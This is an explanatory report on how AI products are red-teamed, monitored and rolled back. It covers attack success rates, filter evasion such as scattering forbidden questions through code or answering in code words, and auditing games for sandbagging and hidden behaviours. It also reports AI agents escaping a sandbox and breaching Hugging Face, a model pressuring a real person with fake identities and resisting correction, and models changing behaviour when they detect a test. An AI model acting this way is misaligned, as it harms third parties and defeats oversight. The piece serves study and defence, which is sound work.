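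Microsoft's threat models include an "actor" with no bad intentions. In one set of operations, the red team played a bereaved user, a user looking for mental health advice and a user who intended self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when someone has worked to extract it. In *How to deploy AI safely*, Zunger, Microsoft's deputy security chief for AI, recommends test cases for intended uses, confused users and hostile users.

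The company next decides how much access to give the testers. With an ordinary account, they use the product as the public does, including its filters and system prompt. Testing the model without filters shows them what would happen if the filters failed. If they have the weights, they can also retrain the model. An ordinary account would be enough to test the chat update, provided the testers had the merged version with the memory feature switched on, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

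Access also determines whether the exercise tests the model or the whole system. Microsoft's team examined a video-processing application and found that an outdated software component could let an attacker reach internal resources. A team that only typed prompts into the language model would have missed this fault, which was unrelated to the model. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues for extending the exercise across the system's whole life, from the first proposal, when the team should ask whether the job needs AI at all, to retirement.

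Before testing starts, the team has to write down what counts as a successful attack. In the example, it could be an answer that endorses stopping the medicine and doesn't suggest talking to a doctor. Some answers will still be hard to classify, such as one that praises the user's courage for three paragraphs and mentions a doctor in the last line. If the team decides how to count such cases afterwards, its members can shift the result either way.

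Then the testers hold their conversations, recording each one with the model version and settings so that others can reproduce it. They repeat important conversations because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. In medicine, weapons and computer security, the team needs specialists to judge the answers. Testers also need to be free to stop, since many spend their days reading disturbing material.

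Grading a finding's severity is harder than for ordinary software. A conventional security hole usually works every time, and an engineer can explain it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a model gives a harmful answer, the team may not know how likely it is to recur, why it happened or which other prompts would produce it. A sensible grade reflects both how bad the answer is and how often it appears. For example, endorsing a user's decision to stop treatment in one of 50 conversations would rank above praising a hopeless business plan in all of them.

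After the red team reports its findings, someone repairs the system. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams do the repairs. After a repair, the red team tests again with both the reported wordings and new ones, because the repair may block only the examples in the report. It should also try harmless requests, because a repair can make the system refuse those too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) mentions safety-trained models that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. Microsoft repeated the cycle of attack and repair several times on Phi-3, its family of small language models.

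### Who does the attacking

Manual red teaming is slow. Microsoft built a tool called PyRIT that generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks and scores the replies, so a small team can repeat an attempt hundreds of times. The scoring is reliable for plain cases such as hate speech but less so for specialist subjects. Automation has since gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet from inside its research systems, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be cut off from. These attacks target the containment around the model. Exercises with capable agents can themselves be dangerous. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has disclosed one in which agents acted against real people and organisations.

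A company's own staff know the system best, but Feffer and colleagues suspect that they may never recommend blocking a release. Outsiders are freer to recommend it but usually cannot enforce it. Time matters as much as independence. Testing lasted six or seven months in two of the company exercises Feffer's team studied, while crowdworkers and visitors to a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task. People with so little time tend to choose subjects where a bad answer is easy to get, so harder subjects may go untested. A bounty, which pays members of the public for each valid finding, at least gives them a reason to persist.

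### What an attack success rate means

Many exercises report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. The chance that an attacker eventually succeeds also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

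| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attacks on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a rate of about 3.4 per cent. Every model proved vulnerable. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

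Some published attack success rates already include repeated attempts. In one of AISI's early tests, four models gave harmful responses in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when researchers performed the same attack patterns five times in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. If one success in five attempts was enough to count, a success rate of 37 per cent per attempt would produce the 90 per cent figure.

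Real attempts are seldom independent, however. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that every attack works one time in 100, or that one attack in 100 works every time. In the first case, repeating an attack raises the chance of success as the table predicts. In the second, repeating a failed attack is useless, but whoever finds one that works can keep using it and share it with others. A good report therefore gives both the number of different attacks and the number of times the team tried each one.

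Ordinary users do not repeat a question until it goes wrong, but there are so many of them that even rare failures will reach some. Suppose that one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 asked about stopping a medicine, and that the model gave a dangerous answer 1 per cent of the time. It would then give 500 dangerous answers to 50,000 questions a week.

The number of successful attacks is also uncertain, because a person or a program has to decide which answers are harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automatic judges over the same 1,040 answers from two older open models under one known attack. The reported success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent across the judges.

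One judge rated the first model as more vulnerable, by 4.4 per cent to 1.9 per cent, but that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another rated the second model as more vulnerable, by 7.7 per cent to 3.5 per cent, largely because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The paper's first author labelled all the answers by hand and found almost no difference between the models. Because her labels are one person's reading, the researchers treat them as a reference point, not as the truth.

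The cutoff had a similar effect. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent. Large differences held up better across judges. A second attack beat the first by a wide margin under all eight. A reader can probably trust a 60-point gap between two attacks, but not a three-point gap between two models.

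### Results from 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) avoids some of these problems by measuring how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The testers found one in every system they tested, but the time needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), who leads the red team that did the work, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that it rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

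The improvement is uneven. Davies reports that breaking a model's defences took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies build some safeguards for a single subject, which leaves other harmful content easier to obtain. More capable models were not reliably safer either. In a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. Models with published weights are the hardest to protect, because anyone can remove their safety training and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer controls.

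The same team's newest figure comes from May 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of the latest ChatGPT. The subject and probably the model differ from those in the seven-hour result, so comparing the two times does not show whether defences have stopped improving.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested four leading models under identical conditions and announced the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). For each model, the group combined more than 60 publicly documented methods into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in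 one of these areas. FAR.AI found 448 universal attacks on Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost of one above $14,200 for those two models.

The price of an attack is easier to use than a percentage because a defender can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. The comparison also shows the limits of one company's safeguards, since someone whom Claude refuses can take the same request to Grok.

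By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no overall success rate, which would mean very little because the targets included bare models, office assistants and image generators, and the harms ranged from data theft to stereotypes. They instead describe what the team learned. They found, for instance, that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, so a defence tested only against sophisticated methods may be weak against the attackers it is likely to meet.

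### The charge of theatre

Feffer and colleagues object that one name covers all these activities. They studied six exercises, run by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the DEF CON organisers, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what an exercise should cover, who should take part or what the organisers should publish. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour. All six uncovered problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

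They use "security theater", meaning a show of protection that mainly reassures the audience, to describe the treatment of red teaming as an answer to every safety concern. At the time, a US presidential order mentioned the practice eight times but left most of the details open. They say that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they concede that companies may do more in private than they disclose. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls the work "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the findings, repairs the faults and checks the repairs.

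Practitioners accept much of this. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that securing AI systems will never be complete, and they aim instead to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They also regard producing comparable scores as the job of benchmarks, not red teaming. On that view, the variety Feffer's team criticizes is partly deliberate, because a test of a medical assistant ought to differ from a test of an image generator.

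UK AISI says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic exposed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to fixes. OpenAI says it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards. None of the companies in Feffer's six cases had held back a model in this way. OpenAI attributes the delay to those standards as a whole, so red teaming can explain only part of it. All this evidence comes from the organisations that took part.

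The reply is weakest on reporting. Bullwinkel and colleagues list how to standardise methods and findings as an open question. Feffer and colleagues had already drafted a list of things to settle and disclose, including the version tested, the acceptable level of risk, the time and money spent, and who is responsible for repairs. A company could publish most of that without helping an attacker. If it publishes only the fact that red teaming took place, outsiders can't tell whether experts spent a month on it or an afternoon, so the charge of theatre is fair.

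### What a clean result is worth

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence that none does. Suppose 1,000 independent attacks all fail. If each had a 0.3 per cent chance of success, this would still happen about one time in 20 (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the tester cannot confidently rule out a success rate just below 0.3 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

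Even this applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried. FAR.AI drew on methods that were already public and calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". In February 2026 UK AISI announced a new automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A company whose model had passed every earlier test could not have learned from those tests whether the model would withstand this technique.

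The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. AISI's staff searched the records of more than 2,700 test runs for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. They found none, but in a few cases a model detected that it was being evaluated and changed its behaviour. Test results also apply only to the version tested.

The most common gap is probably that nobody tested for the fault, as with sycophancy in the April update. A clean result is more useful when the company states whom the testers played, what access they had, how long they tried and what they would have counted as a failure. Readers could then see that nobody had played a patient thinking of stopping his medicine.

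## Blue teams and the division of labour

Defenders expect every release to contain faults that no red team found. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while the safeguards have to hold every time, so defenders think lasting safety depends on how quickly an operator can detect, contain and repair a failure. The record of individual defences supports this view. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) mentions a leading defence for language models that was publicly broken within hours of its release.

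After a break-in, the defender's odds improve, because most attackers still have several steps to take and the defender needs to notice only one. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untested software, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring switched on. The monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, which would have given the defenders more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay probably shows the monitoring at its best, because OpenAI expanded it after the attack and knew what to look for.

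### Permissions, filters and logs

The blue team on a live service begins by limiting what the system can do. A wrong answer does less damage if the model cannot act on it. If a user is thinking of stopping his medicine, a chatbot that can cancel his prescription can do more harm than one that can only talk to him. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked permission rules for AI agents third among the field's most important needs. Limits also need checking once they are set. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web names into numeric addresses.

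Filters inspect whatever the permissions let through. Anthropic's older filters checked the user's request and the model's answer separately, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways round them. Attackers scattered a forbidden question in harmless-looking pieces through a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. They also had the model answer in code words, such as calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless when checked without the question.

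Anthropic's replacement reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. Red-teamers found 13 serious holes in 695,000 attempts against the old filters and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. Because they found only two holes in the new filter, the true improvement could be larger or smaller. These filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not have caught dangerous flattery, which needs its own filter.

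The blue team also needs logs, which should record the text of each conversation, the tools the model called, and the version, system prompt and settings at the time. Without the version, nobody could tell whether dangerous answers about medicine began with an update or had always been there. OpenAI could replay the Hugging Face attack only because it had a record of what the agents did. But a store of private conversations is also a hazard, since a leak would expose what people told the chatbot about their health. Someone has to decide who may read the logs and how long to keep them.

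### Why most alarms are false

Triage means deciding which alarms deserve attention and in what order. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, or about 10,000. The team therefore receives about 10,090 flags a day, of which about one in 112 is real.

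Let *b* be the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful ones that the detector flags and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags. The share of flags that are real is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Harm is so rare here (*b* = 0.00001) that *f* matters far more than *s*. If a detector caught all 100 harmful conversations but raised the same number of false flags, less than 1 per cent of its flags would be real. If it caught only 90 but flagged just 0.01 per cent of harmless conversations, about 8 per cent would be real.

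If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, 10,090 flags take about 840 hours. At seven working hours a shift, the company needs 120 reviewers on duty every day, including weekends. Each reviewer reads 84 conversations a shift and on average finds fewer than one real case. Reviewers who see almost only false alarms will probably start to dismiss flags without checking them carefully, and so catch fewer than the expected 90 cases.

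The usual remedy is tiered review, in which a slower and more careful program checks the flags before any person does. In the table below, the second check keeps 90 per cent of the real flags and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first detector | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
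| After the second check | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

With the second check, two or three reviewers could read everything that reaches them, and nearly half the cases would be real, but it would miss nine more real cases a day. These figures hold only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, because a copy of the first detector would pass on all its false flags.

Anthropic's current filter works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity that takes almost no computation. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's judgements overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' judgements did with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system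 marked 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version. At the lower rate, the example service would make 5,000 refusals a day, nearly all of them mistaken if only 100 conversations are harmful.

That may be acceptable for a refusal, which causes a harmless user some annoyance, but it would be absurd for an alarm that wakes an engineer or starts a rollback. The team therefore needs a separate threshold for each response, and the most disruptive response needs the strictest threshold. OpenAI monitors its models in training in a similar way. Probes run first, then other models review the reasoning and tool use, and then investigative agents read the full transcript and decide whether to call a person.

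Tiers do not help catch the ten harmful conversations the first detector missed. Random checks would probably not find them either, since someone who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A team can estimate its catch rate only by planting conversations it already knows to be harmful, which the red team can supply.

Grouping similar cases also saves work. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to banks and other businesses. Software picks out conversations unlike anything in the filter's training data, sorts them into clusters and passes a cluster to the blue team once it contains 30 conversations. The blue team then judges whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise. A rare harm may never reach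 30, so a company also needs a way to handle single severe complaints. The leading developers have many cases to sort. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

### Containment, repair and handover

Once a flag is confirmed, the blue team tries to contain the harm, often before it knows the cause. It can switch off a tool, tighten a filter, suspend an account or limit a feature to fewer users. OpenAI's late-night change to the system prompt in April 2025 was this kind of containment.

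Instructions may not be enough to stop a model that is acting on its own. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test by UK AISI in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. Anthropic said the model was "very difficult to shift" from the attack, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. A blue team therefore needs to be able to cut such a model's connection or revoke its permissions.

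The best way to repair a filter depends on how it goes wrong. When Sangfor's filter received an unfamiliar kind of request, it tended to err in one direction. It missed more than half of the requests for help with gambling, but wrongly blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play prompts. Ming and colleagues got poor results when they retrained it only on examples it had difficulty with, and much better ones when they added some easy examples, mostly of the kind it already handled well. Similarly, a filter for the medicine case that was trained only on dangerous conversations might block every patient who mentions coming off a drug, including those whose doctors have told them to.

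The blue team cannot fix some faults itself. It can filter the worst answers about medicine, but a tendency to agree with people affects almost everything a model writes, and the quickest fix is to restore an earlier version. The team then hands the case to the people who can order a rollback. A useful case file gives the affected version, when the problem began, an estimate of how many users encountered it, a few typical conversations, the containment already in place and whether the count has passed the rollback trigger.

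Teams should write this procedure down before they need it. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, just behind red-teaming specifications, though neither made their top ten for importance. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for a company that sells red-teaming, a connection disclosed in the paper. RAND, the research institute where several others work, had independent reviewers check for bias.

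### Adapting after a few attacks

Peng and colleagues tested how much a defender can learn from a few attacks. They used six known jailbreak strategies against three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones, each behind a filter that checks incoming requests. They gave the defence one successful attack for each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each attack, applying the same trick to other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on these imitations and on harmless questions.

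The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attempts with the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on variants the filter had not seen, such as requests in Morse code instead of a simple letter-shifting cipher. Without the imitations, 12 per cent of attacks still got through on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set. Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly.

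The experiment assumes that the operator notices successful attacks soon after they happen, and the false-alarm figures show how hard that can be. Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response suits harms that build up over many conversations, but may not be enough where one answer can do serious damage. For example, improving the filter the next day does not help a user who stopped his heart medicine after one bad reply.

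Later systems do more of the work automatically. The filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for requests unlike its training data and learns from them. It reached its best performance after a median of two updates, though more complex attacks took longer and often ended with a weaker defence. Ming and colleagues tried the same system on two kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text. The detector never flagged either kind, so the filter never adapted. They were testing a competitor to their own product, but the weakness is plausible. The detector would probably miss flattery too, because it also looks like ordinary conversation.

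### How long repairs take

Public figures on speed start and stop the clock at different points.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | Model reaches the internet | Monitoring raises an alert | Within 15 minutes |
| Same run | Alert | A person starts to review it | 3 minutes |
| Sangfor filter, April to June 2026 | Blue team starts to confirm a threat | Retrained filter passes its tests | 16 to 24 hours |
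| Sangfor filter, by hand | Work on a threat begins | Retrained filter passes its tests | 40 to 90 hours |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to police, 2026 | 18 July, the day of the tip | 9 October, public disclosure | 83 days |

OpenAI's figures stop when a person opens the alert, so they exclude containment. Sangfor's cover the repair, which needs about two hours of human work, but not the time a threat went unnoticed or the wait for release approval. Its automated system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months, whereas the blue team had closed three or four a month by hand. It failed on an attack in a language for which it could not write good training examples. Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each threat, partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system false examples. All these figures come from the companies themselves.

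The longest delays come before anyone looks for a problem. On 28 September 2026 the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government about failed attempts by AI agents to hack a national archive website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were, though the attempts resembled others it had attributed to OpenAI's agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and most other uses. This should shorten the delay, but outsiders could only tell whether it has if the time from first harm to containment were published regularly.

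### Who does what

The division of labour below would suit a chat service. It adds a referee, who belongs to neither team.

| | Red team | Blue team | Referee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How could someone make this system cause a loss? | Is the system causing harm now, and how can we stop it? | Did the attack work, and does the repair hold? |
| Access | The product as a user or attacker has it, plus any extra access the scope allows | Live logs, filters, permissions and alarms | Both teams' records and the plan of the exercise |
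| Output | Failures that others can reproduce, each linked to a loss | Contained incidents, repairs and case files | A verdict on each attack and each repair |
| Must not decide | Whether a repair of its own finding is good enough | Whether its own repair is good enough, or which attacks are fair | Whether the company releases or rolls back |

The Carnegie Mellon University slides *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) propose that the red and blue teams both use a security version of STPA. Traditionally, according to the slides, the blue team installs the controls that the rules prescribe and the red team looks for ways past them. Under the proposal, the blue team designs the system to stay within safe limits, and the red team tries to cause its most harmful behaviour.

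The blue and red teams both follow the four steps of STPA, one to defend the system and the other to attack it. The blue team lists every loss it must prevent, while the red team picks the losses it wants to cause. The blue team then draws the real control structure, and the red team, which has no plans of the system, works out what any system of that kind must be able to do. Both look for unsafe control actions and for attacks that would produce them. Finally, the blue team favours repairs that block many attacks at once, and the red team favours attacks that would work whatever the system's design. For the chat service, the red team might try to persuade the model over several weeks that a user's doctor is lying to him, since any chatbot with a memory could be vulnerable to this.

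Walsh and colleagues had a blue team and a red team analyse the hazards in a design for a swarm of drones guarding a military base, with an AI agent between the drones and one human operator. The teams named the same four losses, but the blue team put loss of life first and the red team put the theft of sensitive information first. The red team also named a hazard that the blue team had missed, a drone that nobody can control.

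The red team proposed 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant. The blue team had not anticipated 11, and 10 were at least partly successful. An attack using soldiers disguised as friendly forces failed because the design identified friends by special tags. Decoy signals that drew a drone away from the real intruder worked, and the blue team had no defence against them. The teams could not determine on paper whether some attacks would work. One of these used printed patterns that hide a person from image-recognition software, and Walsh and colleagues marked it for practical testing.

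They conclude that the method helps blue teams anticipate attacks. The figures give this modest support, since a blue team working alone would have missed about half of the attacks. There was only one exercise with one pair of teams, so it cannot show how either team would have done with another method.

### Grading, blind exercises and joint ones

A red team that retests a repair will naturally try its original attack first, and it has a stake in the verdict. It benefits from keeping a finding open if it gets credit for serious findings, and from closing it if it has to clear its list before a launch. The referee should therefore choose the test cases and count the results, using the written definition of success.

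Blue teams need the same check. Ming and colleagues tested their filter on Sangfor's own traffic and on three sets of attacks rebuilt from published research. Their score, out of 100, falls both when the filter misses a threat and when it blocks a harmless request. For all three kinds of attack, the final filter scored slightly lower on the outside set than on Sangfor's own, and the widest gap was 97.0 against 92.4.

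In a blind exercise the blue team does not know when or how the red team will attack, so the result shows what the defenders would notice on an ordinary day. If the red team slips 200 harmful conversations into the traffic and the blue team finds 120, the catch rate is about 60 per cent. In a joint exercise, which security staff call purple teaming because it mixes red and blue, the teams work side by side. The red team runs an attack, both teams check whether it set off an alarm, the blue team adjusts the detector, and the red team tries again.

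The blue team learns faster when it works jointly with the red team, but joint exercises can't measure how well it performs, because it knows what is coming. A sensible order is to begin with a blind exercise, work jointly on whatever the blue team missed, and finish with another blind exercise that uses new attacks. On a live service, the referee has to know about every planned attack. Otherwise a manager might roll back the product because of a fake incident, or the blue team might dismiss a real one as part of the exercise.

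### Searching for a hidden fault

An auditing game is a blind exercise in which a red team hides a fault in a model and a blue team looks for it. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran one at UK AISI and reported it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). It was inspired by a game that Marks and others had reported earlier that year. The hidden fault was sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during tests. Each team had three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged unless the input contained a secret password and three that did not sandbag. Unlike the red team in the earlier game, it could give the models that did not sandbag odd habits to make them look suspicious, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer.

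The referee enforced the rules and judged the arguments. The blue team could not learn how the red team had trained the models, and its members had to report any leak. To win, the blue team had to put at least 90 per cent confidence on each sandbagging model and no more than 50 per cent on each innocent one, with evidence the referee could follow. It therefore could not win by suspecting every model.

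In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours and could question the models and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and declared only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit for release. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. A single worked example was enough to bring out Cedar's hidden ability. The blue team now judged two of the five correctly, but it had become less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, which it had caught in the first phase.

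The blue team ran out of time to train every model on every test. Later analysis suggested that more training would have exposed the second sandbagger. But both teams knew the answers by then, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a method that works under those conditions might have failed in the blind game. The result is a warning about false confidence. With one blue team and a handful of models, it is little evidence of how often auditors in general would fail.

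Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used a larger sample by replacing the human blue team with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to admit to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with a tool that had another model write many varied prompts and collect the replies.

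More access did not always help. Tools for examining a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tools, and one that steered the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Results also depended on how the behaviour had been planted. The best tool found more than 80 per cent of behaviours learned from written descriptions, but it was hardly better than chat on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

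Two of the planted behaviours resemble the April fault. The agent reliably found flattery by chatting, because the model flattered in ordinary answers. It found deference, the habit of giving way to what the user believes, in only 17 of 64 runs, but in 41 when it could also read summaries of longer test conversations. A blue team that wants to catch a model agreeing with a user about his medicine would therefore benefit from checking whole conversations as well as single replies.

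## Staged release and tested rollback

A red team may try a few thousand conversations before a release, but a popular chat service handles millions a day, so some faults will appear only in use. People who favour reversibility therefore give a new version to a small share of users first, expand access in steps (a staged release), and keep the old version ready in case they have to go back.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for dealing with dangerous models already in public use, gives several reasons why tests before release will miss problems. A live model interacts with software, organisations and attackers that no test environment contains. Some harms take months to develop, and people keep extending a model after its release. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour. The old limit had been stopping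 home-made agents a few minutes into each hour. Under the new limit the agents become useful, and journalists find that a political group is using them to destabilise a small country's government. A test of the model would not have revealed this danger, because the model had not changed.

### From canaries to Tay

Software companies used staged releases long before chatbots. Google's engineers call the first small release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, even a fully automated release process cannot catch every defect before real traffic arrives. Beyer, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Google SRE工作手册*, the Chinese edition of the handbook, give the example of a new version that fails on 20 per cent of requests. If it receives only 5 per cent of traffic,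 1 per cent of all requests fail. The engineers compare the error rates of the old and new versions, continue if the rates are similar, and pause or roll back if they are far apart.

In a staged release, comparing the new version with the old one is easy for ordinary software because a failed request usually produces an error code. But when a chatbot tells someone to stop taking heart medicine, the server still records the request as successful.

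Some early AI products had no previous version to go back to. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users got it to post racist abuse, and the company took it offline after 16 hours. Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it made things up. Both were withdrawals, which means taking a model out of service whether or not an earlier version replaces it. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither product had been available long enough for many others to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once customers have built products on it. OpenAI's retreat over GPT-4o in August 2025 partly supports this concern, although the difficulty in that case was users' attachment to the model.

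### How a staged release works

The team can begin with shadow running, which exposes no users to the new version. It sends the new version a copy of live traffic and compares the answers with those of the current version, while users see only the current version's answers. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested shadow running on a simulated robot arm whose skills, such as grasping and placing objects, were repeatedly upgraded, sometimes with deliberate faults. Isolated tests produced 60 per cent of the detections and shadow running the other 40 per cent. Only shadow running caught skills that kept retrying under live timing.

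A chat service would probably gain less from shadow running, which can compare only one answer at a time because the user's next message responds to the old version's answer. The comparison covers single answers, so a version that draws people in over 50 messages might look almost normal.

In the first live stage, perhaps 1 per cent of users get the new version. The team should choose these users at random and keep them on that version. If the team sent a random 1 per cent of requests to the new version, someone who made 100 requests would probably get it at least once, and the team could not track its effect on one person over several weeks.

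A staged release can limit what the new version does as well as how many users get it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes rules for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. It would also limit which tools the new version can use, how many times it can call them, what data it can read and how long it can run. If an agent can change records, Lonkar thinks shadow running or human approval may suit it better than a live trial. The new version must not alter itself during the trial, because the team would then be watching a different version from the one that passed the tests.

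Before the first stage begins, the team sets triggers, the conditions under which someone must restrict, withdraw or roll back the system. The hazard analysis called for hourly test conversations about a user's plan to stop taking medication. A trigger might be that the new version goes along with the plan in more than two out of 200 conversations. The April 2025 trial of GPT-4o had a small stage but no such measure of harm.

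Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each day's check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a team that checks independent data every day for a fortnight has about a 51 per cent chance of at least one. Lonkar therefore asks for statistics designed for repeated checks, or for simple fixed limits.

A biased automatic judge can also lead a team to accept harmful changes. In Lonkar's simulation, harmful changes lowered the true score by 0.10, and a change needed a gain of 0.05 to pass. A judge that scored every change 0.25 too high made the harmful ones look like gains of 0.15. A procedure that used this judge's scores without checking them accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A procedure that first measured the judge's error against a trusted reference accepted none, but with only 5,000 samples per measurement it also rejected about a third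 of the good changes. These numbers are synthetic and do not come from a real agent.

If no trigger fires, the team widens the release, for example to 5, 25 and then 100 per cent, and waits at each step. If one fires, the person with authority to stop the release gives the order and the engineers restore the old version. They then check that every user has it and that the failure rate has fallen. Lonkar recommends that they record which two versions were involved, how many people got the new one, which alerts fired and why they rolled back.

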